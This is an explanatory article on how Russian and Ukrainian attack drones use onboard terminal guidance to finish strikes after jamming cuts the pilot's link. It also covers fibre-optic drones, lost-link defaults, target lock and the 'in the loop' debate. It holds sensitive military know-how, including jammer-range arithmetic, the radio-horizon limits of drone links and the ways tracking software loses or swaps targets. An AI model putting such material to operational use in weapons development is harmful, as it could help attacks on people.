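# Drones that finish their attacks without a pilot: autonomous terminal guidance and jamming in the Russia–Ukraine war

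## What happens when an attack drone loses contact with its pilot?

A drone that lost contact with its pilot in mid-attack used to crash, but one with autonomous terminal guidance may carry on and hit its target. In this kind of guidance, software on board a weapon, rather than a pilot, steers it through the last stretch of its flight. Russia and Ukraine have both fitted such software to small attack drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, largely because jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, kept cutting the drones off from their pilots.

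*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, by C.J. Chivers in The New York Times (December 2025), describes a 2025 strike in which a Ukrainian drone continued its attack after losing its signal. A Russian drone team seemed to have moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a tiny occupied village on the Russian border. One Ukrainian pilot attacked the place twice with ordinary quadcopters (drones with four propellers), but Russian jammers stopped both. Another pilot, Lipa, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator, Bober, checked the camera picture and then a digital map, and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa locked the drone on to it and flicked a switch to give up control. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but kept correcting its heading and speed, and exploded against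 an outside wall. It was unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers, but Lipa expected the team to move out, which was half the purpose of the attack.

### An ordinary attack and its two radio links

Most attack drones in this war still have a pilot at the controls from launch to impact. The usual weapon is the first-person view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap drone whose pilot sees through its camera. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) is a first-hand account by Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team.

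A sortie began with a request from higher command. The team prepared a drone, and about a quarter of the time found a fault that kept it on the ground. Sometimes they waited up to half an hour for a free radio frequency, because as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of them. The pilot flew the drone in goggles that showed the view from its nose, while a navigator watched the same video, along with pictures from reconnaissance drones, and gave the pilot directions to the target. The pilot then flew the drone into the target, and a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms went off. In the best conditions, a sortie took about 15 minutes from request to impact. The drone had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation (sensors that work out position from the craft's own movements), so it relied on the pilot and navigator, several kilometres away, to find its way.

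The attack depends on two radio links, one carrying commands up to the drone and the other carrying video down to the pilot. They often use the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, according to Calibre Defence's *The view from a fibre optic FPV* (2024). Home Wi-Fi routers use the same bands. The commands are simple, such as an order to bank left or give one motor more power. Losing either link is enough to bring down an ordinary FPV drone, because without commands no one is steering it, and without video the pilot can't see where it is going.

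Jamming can disrupt the signal at either the pilot's end or the drone's. Calibre Defence compares it to playing death metal through a much bigger loudspeaker next to friends who are talking over quiet country music. The country music and the friends' voices are still there, but nobody can pick them out.

A jammer has an advantage over the pilot when it is closer to the drone, because in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot's transmitter is ten kilometres from the drone, and a jammer of equal power on the same frequency is half a kilometre from it. The jammer is 20 times closer, so its signal is 20² = 400 times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. Both armies put jammers around the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and air-defence vehicles, so the jamming is strongest as the drone nears its target,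 when the pilot needs the most precise control.

A link can also fail without jamming. A low-flying drone loses contact beyond the radio horizon, the point past which terrain or the Earth's curve blocks the signal. For small quadcopters, the obstacle is often just a hill or a tall building. Jajcay's drones began to lose their connection as they neared the ground, and they couldn't reach some targets behind such obstacles. Pilots worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target, and letting inertia carry it in after they lost control. This worked well enough against a large object but poorly against a doorway or a cellar entrance.

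A pilot may lose contact with a drone, regain it for a few seconds, and lose it again. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone, apparently intercepted by Russian forces, in which signal-loss warnings appear several times early in the recording, well before the self-guided final run.

Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the sorties flown by Jajcay's team. Jamming by the team's own side ended about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3 percent. In total, radio interference ended more than a third of the team's sorties. Other units may have done better, since these figures come from one team in a sector with intense fighting, and Jajcay says commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jammers were almost certainly on.

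Satellite-navigation jamming leaves the pilot's links alone and disrupts the faint signals from GPS and similar satellites that a drone uses to work out its position. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* says that commercial drones usually stop holding their position and start to drift, fall back on whatever other sensors they have, and eventually hover or land. A basic FPV drone has no satellite receiver, so this jamming doesn't affect it. The jamming is a much bigger problem for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres into enemy territory, because no pilot is watching the ground for landmarks.

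### What the drone does next

Pilots call the failure of either link a "lost link". The term comes from ordinary aviation, and CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a set of training notes, lists dull causes for it: interference, broken equipment, terrain, flying too far away. What a drone is set to do when it happens is its lost-link default. The main options are these:

- Crash. A plain FPV drone does this because it has nothing on board that could fly it without commands. Some autopilots also offer it deliberately, as an instruction to cut the motors.
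- Hover, or land on the spot. The drone waits for the link to come back. This needs some means of holding position, and Jajcay notes that FPV drones cannot really hover at all.
- Return. The drone flies back towards its launch point, where the radio may reach it again. This needs a battery with enough left in it and a reliable idea of where home is.
- Self-destruct. The weapon blows itself up, which keeps it out of enemy hands. Some munitions that have no way of landing do this when their operators call off a mission.
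- Continue. The drone carries on with whatever it was doing. For an attack drone this is the continue-the-mission default, and it means going through with the attack.

Hovering, landing and returning to base suit a drone that is meant to be recovered. Fern and colleagues, writing for NASA on emergencies in unmanned flight, describe a pre-programmed route back to base as the typical arrangement. The civil autopilot programs that hobbyists and small manufacturers use offer similar options. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists hold, return, land, two ways of shutting the aircraft down, and doing nothing. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* has an option that sends the aircraft home, or lands it if its satellite position is unusable, as it often would be near the front in Ukraine.

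Cost explains most of this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* describes a Predator, a large American drone, that lost both its video and command links about a minute after a new crew took over. It should then have flown a preset emergency route, but searchers never found it. The loss cost about $4.09 million. Jajcay estimates that the materials for one FPV sortie cost about $500, so the same money would have bought the materials for about 8,000 sorties.

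A one-way attack drone that loses contact has little reason to return, because its user expected to lose it anyway and it would carry a live charge back to the people who launched it. It can instead crash, self-destruct or continue, and only continuing gives it a chance of hitting anything. Some drones that are not weapons also continue. The drone maker DeltaQuad sets its Evo Tactical model to carry on with a planned mission by default, because crews deliberately fly it in radio silence and losing contact does not indicate a problem.

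### Navigation, completion and selection

A drone that "continues" after losing contact may do very different things, depending on its onboard software. Reports on this war often use "autonomous" or "AI drone" for at least three abilities, and a drone may have any one of them without the others.

Some drones can determine their position without satellites. Chivers describes one system for this in detail, a module from the American company Vermeer that weighs about one pound and contains two cameras and a small computer. Its software finds the drone's position by matching the camera images to three-dimensional terrain maps stored on board. The module sends and receives no signals, so an enemy has nothing to jam. Ukrainian units have put it on long-range drones that attack targets in Russia. This kind of navigation gets a weapon to a location but does not by itself involve any judgement about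 what is there.

A drone that loses contact with its pilot may complete its attack, as happened at Borysivka. A person first marks an object in the camera image, which is called designation. The software then follows that object and steers towards it, which is called target lock or, by some developers, "pixel lock". The Bumblebee works this way, as does Underdog, an add-on module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics for other manufacturers' drones. Both need a human to designate the target before the attack, so if the link then fails, the drone continues towards a target that a person chose.

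Machine selection goes further by having the drone's software, rather than a person, pick the particular object to strike. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, makes software that flies a long-range drone to an area such as a seaport, then uses computer vision to find and attack a ship, a fuel tank or a parked aircraft. People still decide where to send the drone and what kind of target it should look for.

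Completion and selection are easy to confuse because they use some of the same technology. The Bumblebee has automatic target recognition, software that finds objects in an image and sorts them into classes. According to its pilots, it draws bright green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them. As long as a person decides which square to attack, the software is recognizing targets but not selecting them. A small change in the software may be enough to move that decision from the person to the drone.

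Even careful sources merge the ability to complete an attack with the ability to fly without GPS. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, separates target recognition from navigation but files the last-mile approach to a target under "autonomous navigation". A reader could easily mistake its findings about completing attacks for findings about flying without GPS. Usage in Ukraine is even looser. CSIS found no formal Ukrainian definition of an autonomous weapon, and some soldiers and officials said "autonomous" when they meant "unmanned".

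American policy draws roughly the same line. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that selects its own target meets this definition, but one that only completes an attack on a marked object does not, because the operator selected the target. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the policy, replaced in 2023, dealt directly with lost links. It said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft that lost communications must not select and engage new targets by itself. Under that rule, the Bumblebee could have finished its dive on the warehouse but could not have looked for a different target.

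### In, on and out of the loop

The more familiar terms describe the human's role. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave definitions that are still in use. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) describes current usage in much the same way.

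*Principles into Practice*, a British text on military ethics, complains that these phrases cause trouble throughout the debate because nobody says which loop they mean. Choosing the target is one loop and flying to it is another. At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober were in the loop for the choice, because the drone would not have attacked that building without them. For the flight, they were in the loop until Lipa flicked the switch. After that they were at most on the loop, and only while the signal held and if the drone would still have obeyed an order to break off. They were out of the loop once the signal was lost, so "human in the loop" and "no human control" both fairly describe the same strike at moments a few seconds apart.

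The terms are not very useful for describing navigation. If a drone uses terrain maps to fly to coordinates set by a person, a human still chose the target, whether or not anyone is watching the drone fly.

Losing the link matters most when the drone selects its own target. While the radio works, a person can approve or veto the drone's choice. X-Drone's founder told Chivers that the company's software for attacking soldiers lets a remote pilot abort an attack the drone has selected, but that the drones could hunt for targets without a pilot if communications fail. It was not clear whether any had done so. Such a drone nominally has a human on the loop. But Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the person is out of the loop in practice, and a veto that depends on a jammable radio link may well fit that description.

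## How did jamming push both sides towards drones that finish attacks alone?

In 2022, most of the jammers that threatened drones over Ukraine were large and mounted on trucks. By 2024, the vehicle or trench under attack often had its own small jammer, and pilots tended to lose control of their drones in the last few hundred metres. This made software worth buying even if it could fly only that last stretch. Both armies also tried other solutions, mainly controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, which may now be more common than using the software.

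### From trucks to trenches

After its army performed poorly in Georgia in 2008, Russia acquired hundreds of new systems for electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, block or deceive an enemy's signals. Its jammers brought down hundreds of Ukrainian drones in the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, according to New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic*. But Russian electronic warfare went badly at the start of the full-scale invasion.

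*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report for the French research institute Ifri, traces the next steps. In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian units used ordinary DJI Mavic quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with large jammers on trucks. Ukrainian crews added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and by autumn they had extended the drones' range to 10.5 kilometres. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026), FPV drones arrived in 2023 as a response to a shortage of artillery shells. These drones could chase a single truck or fly into a dugout, so soldiers wanted a jammer wherever they were. During 2023, jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, and specialists listened for the frequencies enemy drones used so that jammers could target those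 frequencies.

Armies had once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by autumn 2024 the devices were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*.

Such a small jammer can work because it sits on the target. Suppose the pilot is ten kilometres from the target and the jammer has a thousandth of the pilot's transmitting power. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the two signals are equally strong when the drone is √1000, or about 32, times closer to the jammer than to the pilot. That happens roughly 300 metres from the target, when a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour has about 11 seconds left to fly. With a stronger jammer, it happens earlier in the flight.

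Russian FPV drones also used radio at first, and Ukrainian soldiers quickly learned to jam them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. Hunder's Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said that by November 2025, jamming was everywhere along the front and had brought down countless drones on both sides.

### How many drones has jamming brought down?

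The most familiar figure for Ukrainian drone losses, 10,000 a month, comes from a May 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. In the passage quoted in EurAsian Times' *Russia 'Smashing' 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day*, they wrote only that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing to" losses on that scale, so the figure is not a count of jammed drones. They based it on interviews with three unnamed Ukrainian officers and, as UAS Vision noted, did not break it down by model. They also estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front.

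That August, Ukrainian official Yuri Shchyhol said Ukraine was losing 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, according to Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023). That is about 1,300 a month, roughly an eighth of RUSI's number. The two estimates could be closer than they look, because Shchyhol was counting only reconnaissance drones and may have wanted to play down the losses. Neither separates losses to jamming from those to gunfire, bad weather or pilot error. Nor does RUSI's estimate that a quadcopter lasted three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone six, which appears in The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023).

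The highest estimate for FPV drones comes from a Russian counter-drone unit, which told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones around Bakhmut failed to reach their targets. The unit was describing its own success, but EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* attributes the failures to distance and terrain as well as jamming.

Jajcay's log is better evidence, though it covers only one team. Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the logged sorties, so about a third is a reasonable guess for a heavily contested sector in late 2024 and early 2025. There is no good estimate for the whole front.

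### New frequencies and relay drones

The simplest way to counter a jammer is to change the drone's radio frequency. A jammer has to transmit on the frequency the drone is using, and if it covers many frequencies at once, it has less power for each.

In a May 2025 interview, TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, a drone battalion commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, explained the limits of switching channels to avoid jamming. Russian specialists would learn to jam the battalion's command channel, and the Russian army would quickly spread the method among its units. When the battalion switched to another channel, the Russians would learn to jam that one too. The same happened with video. Yas thought the strength of Russian electronic warfare lay in quantity rather than quality, and called it one of the best in the world.

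Drone teams also have only a limited number of frequencies to move to, and other teams are already using them. Frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver jump between channels together, is harder to jam, but Jajcay found it was still rare on FPV drones in 2025.

Another answer is a relay, which picks up the pilot's signal and sends it on from a better position. Yas's crews sometimes land one on the roof of a building before flying an attack drone inside. The relay can be another FPV drone. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker describes the FPV drone as a universal platform that can be a relay, a bomber or a scout, depending on what a crew attaches to it.

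In the earlier example, where the jammer was half a kilometre from the drone and the pilot was ten kilometres away, a relay hovering one kilometre from the drone would cut the jammer's advantage from 400 times to four, if it transmitted at the same power as the pilot. But the relay must also receive the drone's video while close to the jammer. It also takes up more of a crowded spectrum, and the enemy can find it by its transmissions. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the relay drones that serve ground robots as easy to detect.

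Crews can also shorten the distance by carrying the attack drone part of the way on a larger one. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* that these "motherships" were becoming more common by late 2025.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone replaces the radio link with a glass fibre about as thin as a human hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Jammers can't affect this link, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. It can fly along a trench or into a building and still give the pilot a clear picture. It can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle, partly because it has no radio transmitter to drain the battery.

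Both sides had the idea of using fiber-optic drones early. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped* mentions sporadic use in 2022, and Ukraine experimented with them that year but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia was the first to use them widely. TWZ dates this to spring 2024, while Kostiuk and colleagues date the real increase in production to that November. Many of the early attacks targeted Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region, and the Atlantic Council argues that they helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, a Ukrainian electronic warfare commander says that jamming had worked against Russian drones until ones arrived that were immune to it.

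The cable has serious drawbacks. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, which is a lot for a drone whose explosive charge weighs at most 1.5 kilograms, and it makes the drone slower and harder to control. Most units work at ranges of 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), although some teams were starting to fly much further. The drone can't easily circle a target or double back, because it may tangle its own cable. Anything that snags the fibre can end the flight, and in one video a Russian drone cuts a Ukrainian drone's cable with its rotor blades. Several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre for these reasons.

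The fibre is also hard to wind, and a single kink or uneven layer can ruin a spool. Most of Ukraine's winding machines are homemade, while Russia orders finished spools from China. Alexey Babenko, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in spring 2025 that Ukraine's longer spools worked only 30 percent of the time at 15 kilometres, against 80 percent for Russian ones at up to 20 kilometres. Fibre drones avoid jamming, but Yas estimated that even a fully working one had about a 50 percent chance of hitting its target.

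Fibre supply is another problem. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* puts the two armies' combined use at 50 to 60 million kilometres a year, enough to fill 2.5 to 3 million spools of 20 kilometres. Most of it comes from China. Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and Russia's only plant stopped work after Ukrainian air attacks in spring 2025, according to The Insider. Data centres use the same material, and the price of a kilometre of Chinese fibre rose from $2.33 in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry reported price swings of two to six times. In March 2026 it began letting manufacturers adjust their contract prices, because fixed prices had put deliveries at risk, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports.

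### Why fibre and onboard guidance grew together

Fibre drones, which a pilot can steer through a cable all the way to impact, spread first partly because onboard guidance wasn't ready. Both armies had trouble getting drones with machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, so they produced more fibre drones instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Footage from January 2024 shows one of the problems. A Russian Lancet-3, a larger attack drone, locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

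But there was never enough cable for every drone. Ukraine's central procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre drones in 2025, when the country made about 4 million drones of all kinds, according to *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026). That is about 9 percent, although units and volunteers bought more fibre drones on their own. Most of the rest still used radio, and their crews still had to get past the jammers. Kostiuk and colleagues were therefore premature in concluding that fibre had made the electronic warfare race obsolete in 2024.

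Onboard guidance suited radio-controlled drones because manufacturers could add it to existing designs, sometimes with little more than a camera and a chip. The pilot could still fly most of the route by radio and hand over to the software only where the jamming was worst. NORDA Dynamics, the Ukrainian maker of the Underdog module, had sold over 15,000 copies of its targeting software by autumn 2024. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, told Reuters that the software allowed strikes on jammer-protected targets that had not been worth the cost before.

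The two methods also suit different attacks. With fibre, the pilot can search a building, pick out a doorway, or call off the attack at the last second. Onboard guidance can do little of that once the link is lost, but it doesn't need a cable. That advantage matters most for what Ukrainians call "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing craft that attack supply routes up to 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front, well beyond the reach of any current fibre spool. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of onboard guidance on FPV drones to 2025 and sustained attacks by guided middle-strike drones to spring 2026.

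Axe also argues that this guidance largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. That is hard to square with the rapid growth of fibre over the same period:

- In May 2025, fibre drones made up less than 5 percent of those in Yas's battalion. Good ones had a waiting list of two to three months.
- In January 2026, the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Melnyk told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15 percent of drones along the whole front. A Ukrainian pilot's impression was that the Russians had almost completely switched.
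- In May 2026, a Ukrainian drone operator said that 90 percent of the drones in Russian attacks in the Kharkiv combat area used fibre, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast in 2026* (2026).
- By September 2026, fibre drones were 70 percent of those in use by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported.

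These numbers cover different forces and places, and some are one soldier's impression, but they all suggest that fibre was spreading. Crews would have little reason to put up with a heavy, fragile cable if software had already solved the jamming problem.

Figures for onboard guidance are much vaguer. Hunder reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some in thousands of drones, when Russia and Ukraine were each making several million drones a year. Fibre is therefore probably more widely used than onboard guidance at short range, most clearly on the Russian side, but it is hardly an option beyond about 50 kilometres.

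### Distance, scarce pilots and Rubicon

The radio horizon was another reason to want a drone that could finish an attack alone, because a drone that flies too low loses contact with its pilot even without jamming. On perfectly flat ground, the longest possible link in kilometres is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. With the pilot's antenna on a nine-metre mast, a drone 20 kilometres away loses contact only when it drops to about three and a half metres. At that range, hills and buildings matter far more than the curve of the Earth. At 100 kilometres, the drone loses contact below about 450 metres, so a middle-strike drone needs a chain of relays, a satellite link or software that can finish the attack to hit something on the ground.

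Russia put Starlink terminals, which connect to SpaceX's satellite internet service, on long-range drones so that pilots could steer them by live video. Ukraine restricted this in February 2026, according to Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister. A satellite link works beyond the horizon, but only while the user has access to the service.

Good pilots are scarce too. Ukraine's basic course takes about five weeks, but becoming highly proficient can take months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the course and learned on the job, and even experienced ones regularly missed their targets or flew into trees and power lines. Software that handles the final dive takes over one of the hardest parts of the work. A source in the Russian arms industry, who had a product to promote, told the state news agency TASS in August 2025 that AI would cut training by one to two months. The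 source also said that Russian forces had tested a system that lets one operator switch between several FPV drones while the others cruise by themselves, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Kostiuk and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their interviews in Ukraine that armies can't shorten training and so must start it early.

Ukraine is also short of infantry, which Zagorodnyuk says led it to adopt unmanned systems of every kind faster. According to CSIS, the stated aim of Ukraine's work on autonomy is to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in combat.

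The pilots themselves have become targets. The drones the Ukrainian state supplied in 2025 could usually fly no more than five to eight kilometres past the line of contact, so their crews had to work close to the front. Russia set up a unit called Rubicon to find and kill these crews. According to a 2026 RUSI report quoted in Forces News' *Ukraine can't concentrate forces due to Russia's developed precision warfare strategy*, Rubicon also targets Ukrainian jammers, which would help Russia's remaining radio drones get through.

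Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, cited Rubicon as a reason to automate. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, he describes a goal of letting operators fly battlefield drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow later. In the meantime, terminal guidance gives pilots only limited protection, because someone still has to fly the drone to within sight of the target and, with an ordinary radio link, must do so from near the front.

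### Would it have happened without jamming?

The order of events is consistent with jamming having pushed both sides towards autonomous guidance. Small jammers spread in 2023, the same year Russia began developing autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Ukrainian units were using onboard guidance in combat by 2024 and in large numbers from 2025. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because drone production and the demand for pilots were also rising sharply over those years.

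The software's first uses are better evidence of why forces wanted it. If they had mainly wanted to save labour, they would have given it to new pilots for routine attacks, but Ukraine's deputy defence minister Kateryna Chernohorenko told Reuters in 2024 that forces were using it in a targeted way in special operations. Vovchuk pointed to strikes on targets with jammers around them. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Hunder about a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said "we simply could not hit it" without the guidance.

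Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters that the early terminal guidance systems were fairly simple and often relied on commercial technology from before the war. This supports jamming as the cause, because it suggests that the need for such software changed in 2023 and 2024, rather than the ability to make it.

Jamming alone can't explain why armies chose onboard guidance in particular, since it first led Russia to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. Some of the demand for onboard guidance since then comes from a shortage of that cable, so jamming still contributes indirectly. But some comes from middle-strike drones, which would fly beyond the radio horizon even without jamming.

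Even without jamming, these drones would probably have gained some kind of target lock, because it makes a difficult job easier and helps when a hill blocks the signal in the last few metres. It would probably have come later, and it would have worked differently. An operator who switches between several drones needs a link to each of them, and a new pilot who relies on the software for the final dive can still watch the video and break off. For these purposes, an army could have set its drones to abandon the attack when the link failed, with little loss. When the enemy jams signals around nearly every target worth hitting, that setting would waste most of the drones, so the software has to continue the attack without the pilot.

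## How does a drone hold its target without a pilot?

A drone with target lock compares each new camera image with an earlier one of the object its pilot marked, finds the part that matches best, and flies towards it. The simplest software doesn't identify the object, so the drone will attack whatever the pilot marked, even a decoy. It can track a moving car in an open field, but trees, smoke or a second car of the same model may be enough to make it lose the first one.

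### From the pilot's mark to the strike

Small objects are hard to make out in a drone's video, especially the cheap analogue kind that many FPV drones send, so guidance systems often add an enlarged picture of whatever the pilot is pointing at. CSIS describes two Ukrainian systems. With VGI-9, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission and switches on the lock after finding a target. The PIN is there to stop an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting software. With a module from the company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and the software takes over the flying.

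The software then has to find the same object in every new frame. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer drones that follow a person, describes the usual method. The software keeps an image of the marked object as a reference. In each later frame, a neural network proposes several boxes that might contain the object and gives each one a confidence score. The software takes the box with the highest score as the object's new position, but the drone should not act on it if that score is below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the drone less likely to follow the wrong object but more likely to lose its target.

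The flight controller steers by the position of the box. If the box drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left until the box is back in the centre. A consumer drone also moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size, so it stays the same distance from the person. An attack drone keeps closing in, so the box grows. An object's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a truck that is 20 pixels wide from a kilometre away is 200 pixels wide from 100 metres. The software has to keep matching the truck throughout the dive, even as it comes to look very different from the few pixels the pilot marked.

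Onboard software has an advantage over a pilot against a moving target because it has no radio delay. CSIS puts the delay on an FPV drone's radio link at two to three seconds. A car doing 40 kilometres an hour travels 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the car has already left. The software still has more trouble with a car that crosses the drone's path than with one driving away, because the aim has to keep shifting sideways. CSIS expects later versions to predict where a vehicle will go next.

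If the link survives, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone during the dive, for instance towards thinner armour. Without that help, the drone will probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. Operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius". If the software loses the target during the dive, a pilot with a working link can mark it again. Without a link, the drone will miss unless the software finds the target again by itself.

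### Following an image or recognizing an object

Following a patch of image and recognizing an object are different tasks that fail in different ways. A drone can follow a patch of image without identifying the object in it. During a test flight that Chivers watched, the pilot turned the drone until its camera showed the van he was sitting in, and the option to lock on to it briefly appeared on his screen. The pilot alone had to judge whether the van was a sensible target.

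This kind of tracking follows whatever target the pilot chose. If the pilot mistakes a plywood dummy for a howitzer, the software will follow the dummy, because it can compare the object only with the picture of it that the pilot marked.

Developers train automatic target recognition software to recognize whole classes of object in an image. After classifying an object, the software tracks it, according to CSIS. A kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, trained on publicly available images, has separate classes for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among others.

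If a marked truck drives behind a row of trees, software that only follows an image may have nothing left to match, and the truck may no longer resemble the reference image when it comes out at a different angle. Recognition software can search the following frames for anything that looks like a truck, but the label "truck" doesn't identify which truck the pilot marked. If two were on the road, the drone may continue towards the wrong one, and with the link down the pilot won't know. The software would then, in effect, have selected the target, even if nobody designed the drone to do so.

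Many systems combine target recognition with a lock. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartia brigade explained in March 2026 that the Bumblebee also pairs recognition with a lock, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). In principle, a combined system can catch some of its own errors. If the tracking box slides off a truck and onto a hut, the recognized object class changes and the software could reject the new position, but this check couldn't catch a switch to an identical truck.

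### A test in an open field

Chivers gives the best public description of a target lock on a moving vehicle, having watched NORDA Dynamics demonstrate its Underdog module in western Ukraine in summer 2025. The company first tested Underdog on stationary objects and added moving ones through repeated software updates.

In a test of pixel lock, a pilot named Janusz sat in a van and flew an unarmed FPV drone up to about 200 feet (60 metres) while an employee drove an SUV along farm fields less than a mile away. Janusz put a cursor over the SUV, and a steadied close-up appeared in the corner of his screen. He selected pixel lock and took his hands off the controller. The drone went into a slow dive and within seconds had almost reached the windshield, where Janusz took back control and turned it away. He repeated the attack from more than 500 feet (150 metres). The driver kept manoeuvring for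 the next half-hour, but the drone closed in every time Janusz locked it on.

This is good evidence that the software can follow a moving car, but as Chivers points out, the conditions were easy. It was daylight, the drone had a clear view throughout, and there were no branches or power lines in the way. The SUV was slow and alone, so the software never had to distinguish it from other traffic or parked cars.

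NORDA's test also didn't show where the drone would have hit, because Janusz broke off each dive. He needed a working radio link to do that, so the test didn't cover a lost link either. The Bumblebee at Borysivka lost its link and still hit the building its pilot had marked. Hitting a moving vehicle among other vehicles with the link down is much harder than what either drone did.

A captain who brings new technology into the Khartia brigade told Chivers, as did other technicians, that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle, limited in what they can do, and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

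### How a drone loses its target

The common causes are mostly ordinary things that get between a camera and an object, or that make two objects look alike:

- Obstructions. A tree, a bridge or a building hides the object, and the software has nothing to match until it reappears. Partial cover is less of a problem. Xie and colleagues found that trackers mostly kept working when a person hid behind an ordinary umbrella.
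- Smoke, fog, rain, snow and darkness. A thermal camera helps at night because it shows heat rather than light, but CSIS reports that bad weather and darkness can degrade infrared sensors as well as ordinary ones. Radar and sound are possible substitutes, with limits of their own.
- Look-alikes. The highest-scoring box may land on a neighbouring vehicle, or on a piece of background with a similar shape. This may be what happened to the Russian Lancet that swerved off an armoured vehicle and into debris in January 2024, though the footage can't settle it.
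- Clutter. CSIS singles out the dense towns of eastern Ukraine, where even sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators often get confused.

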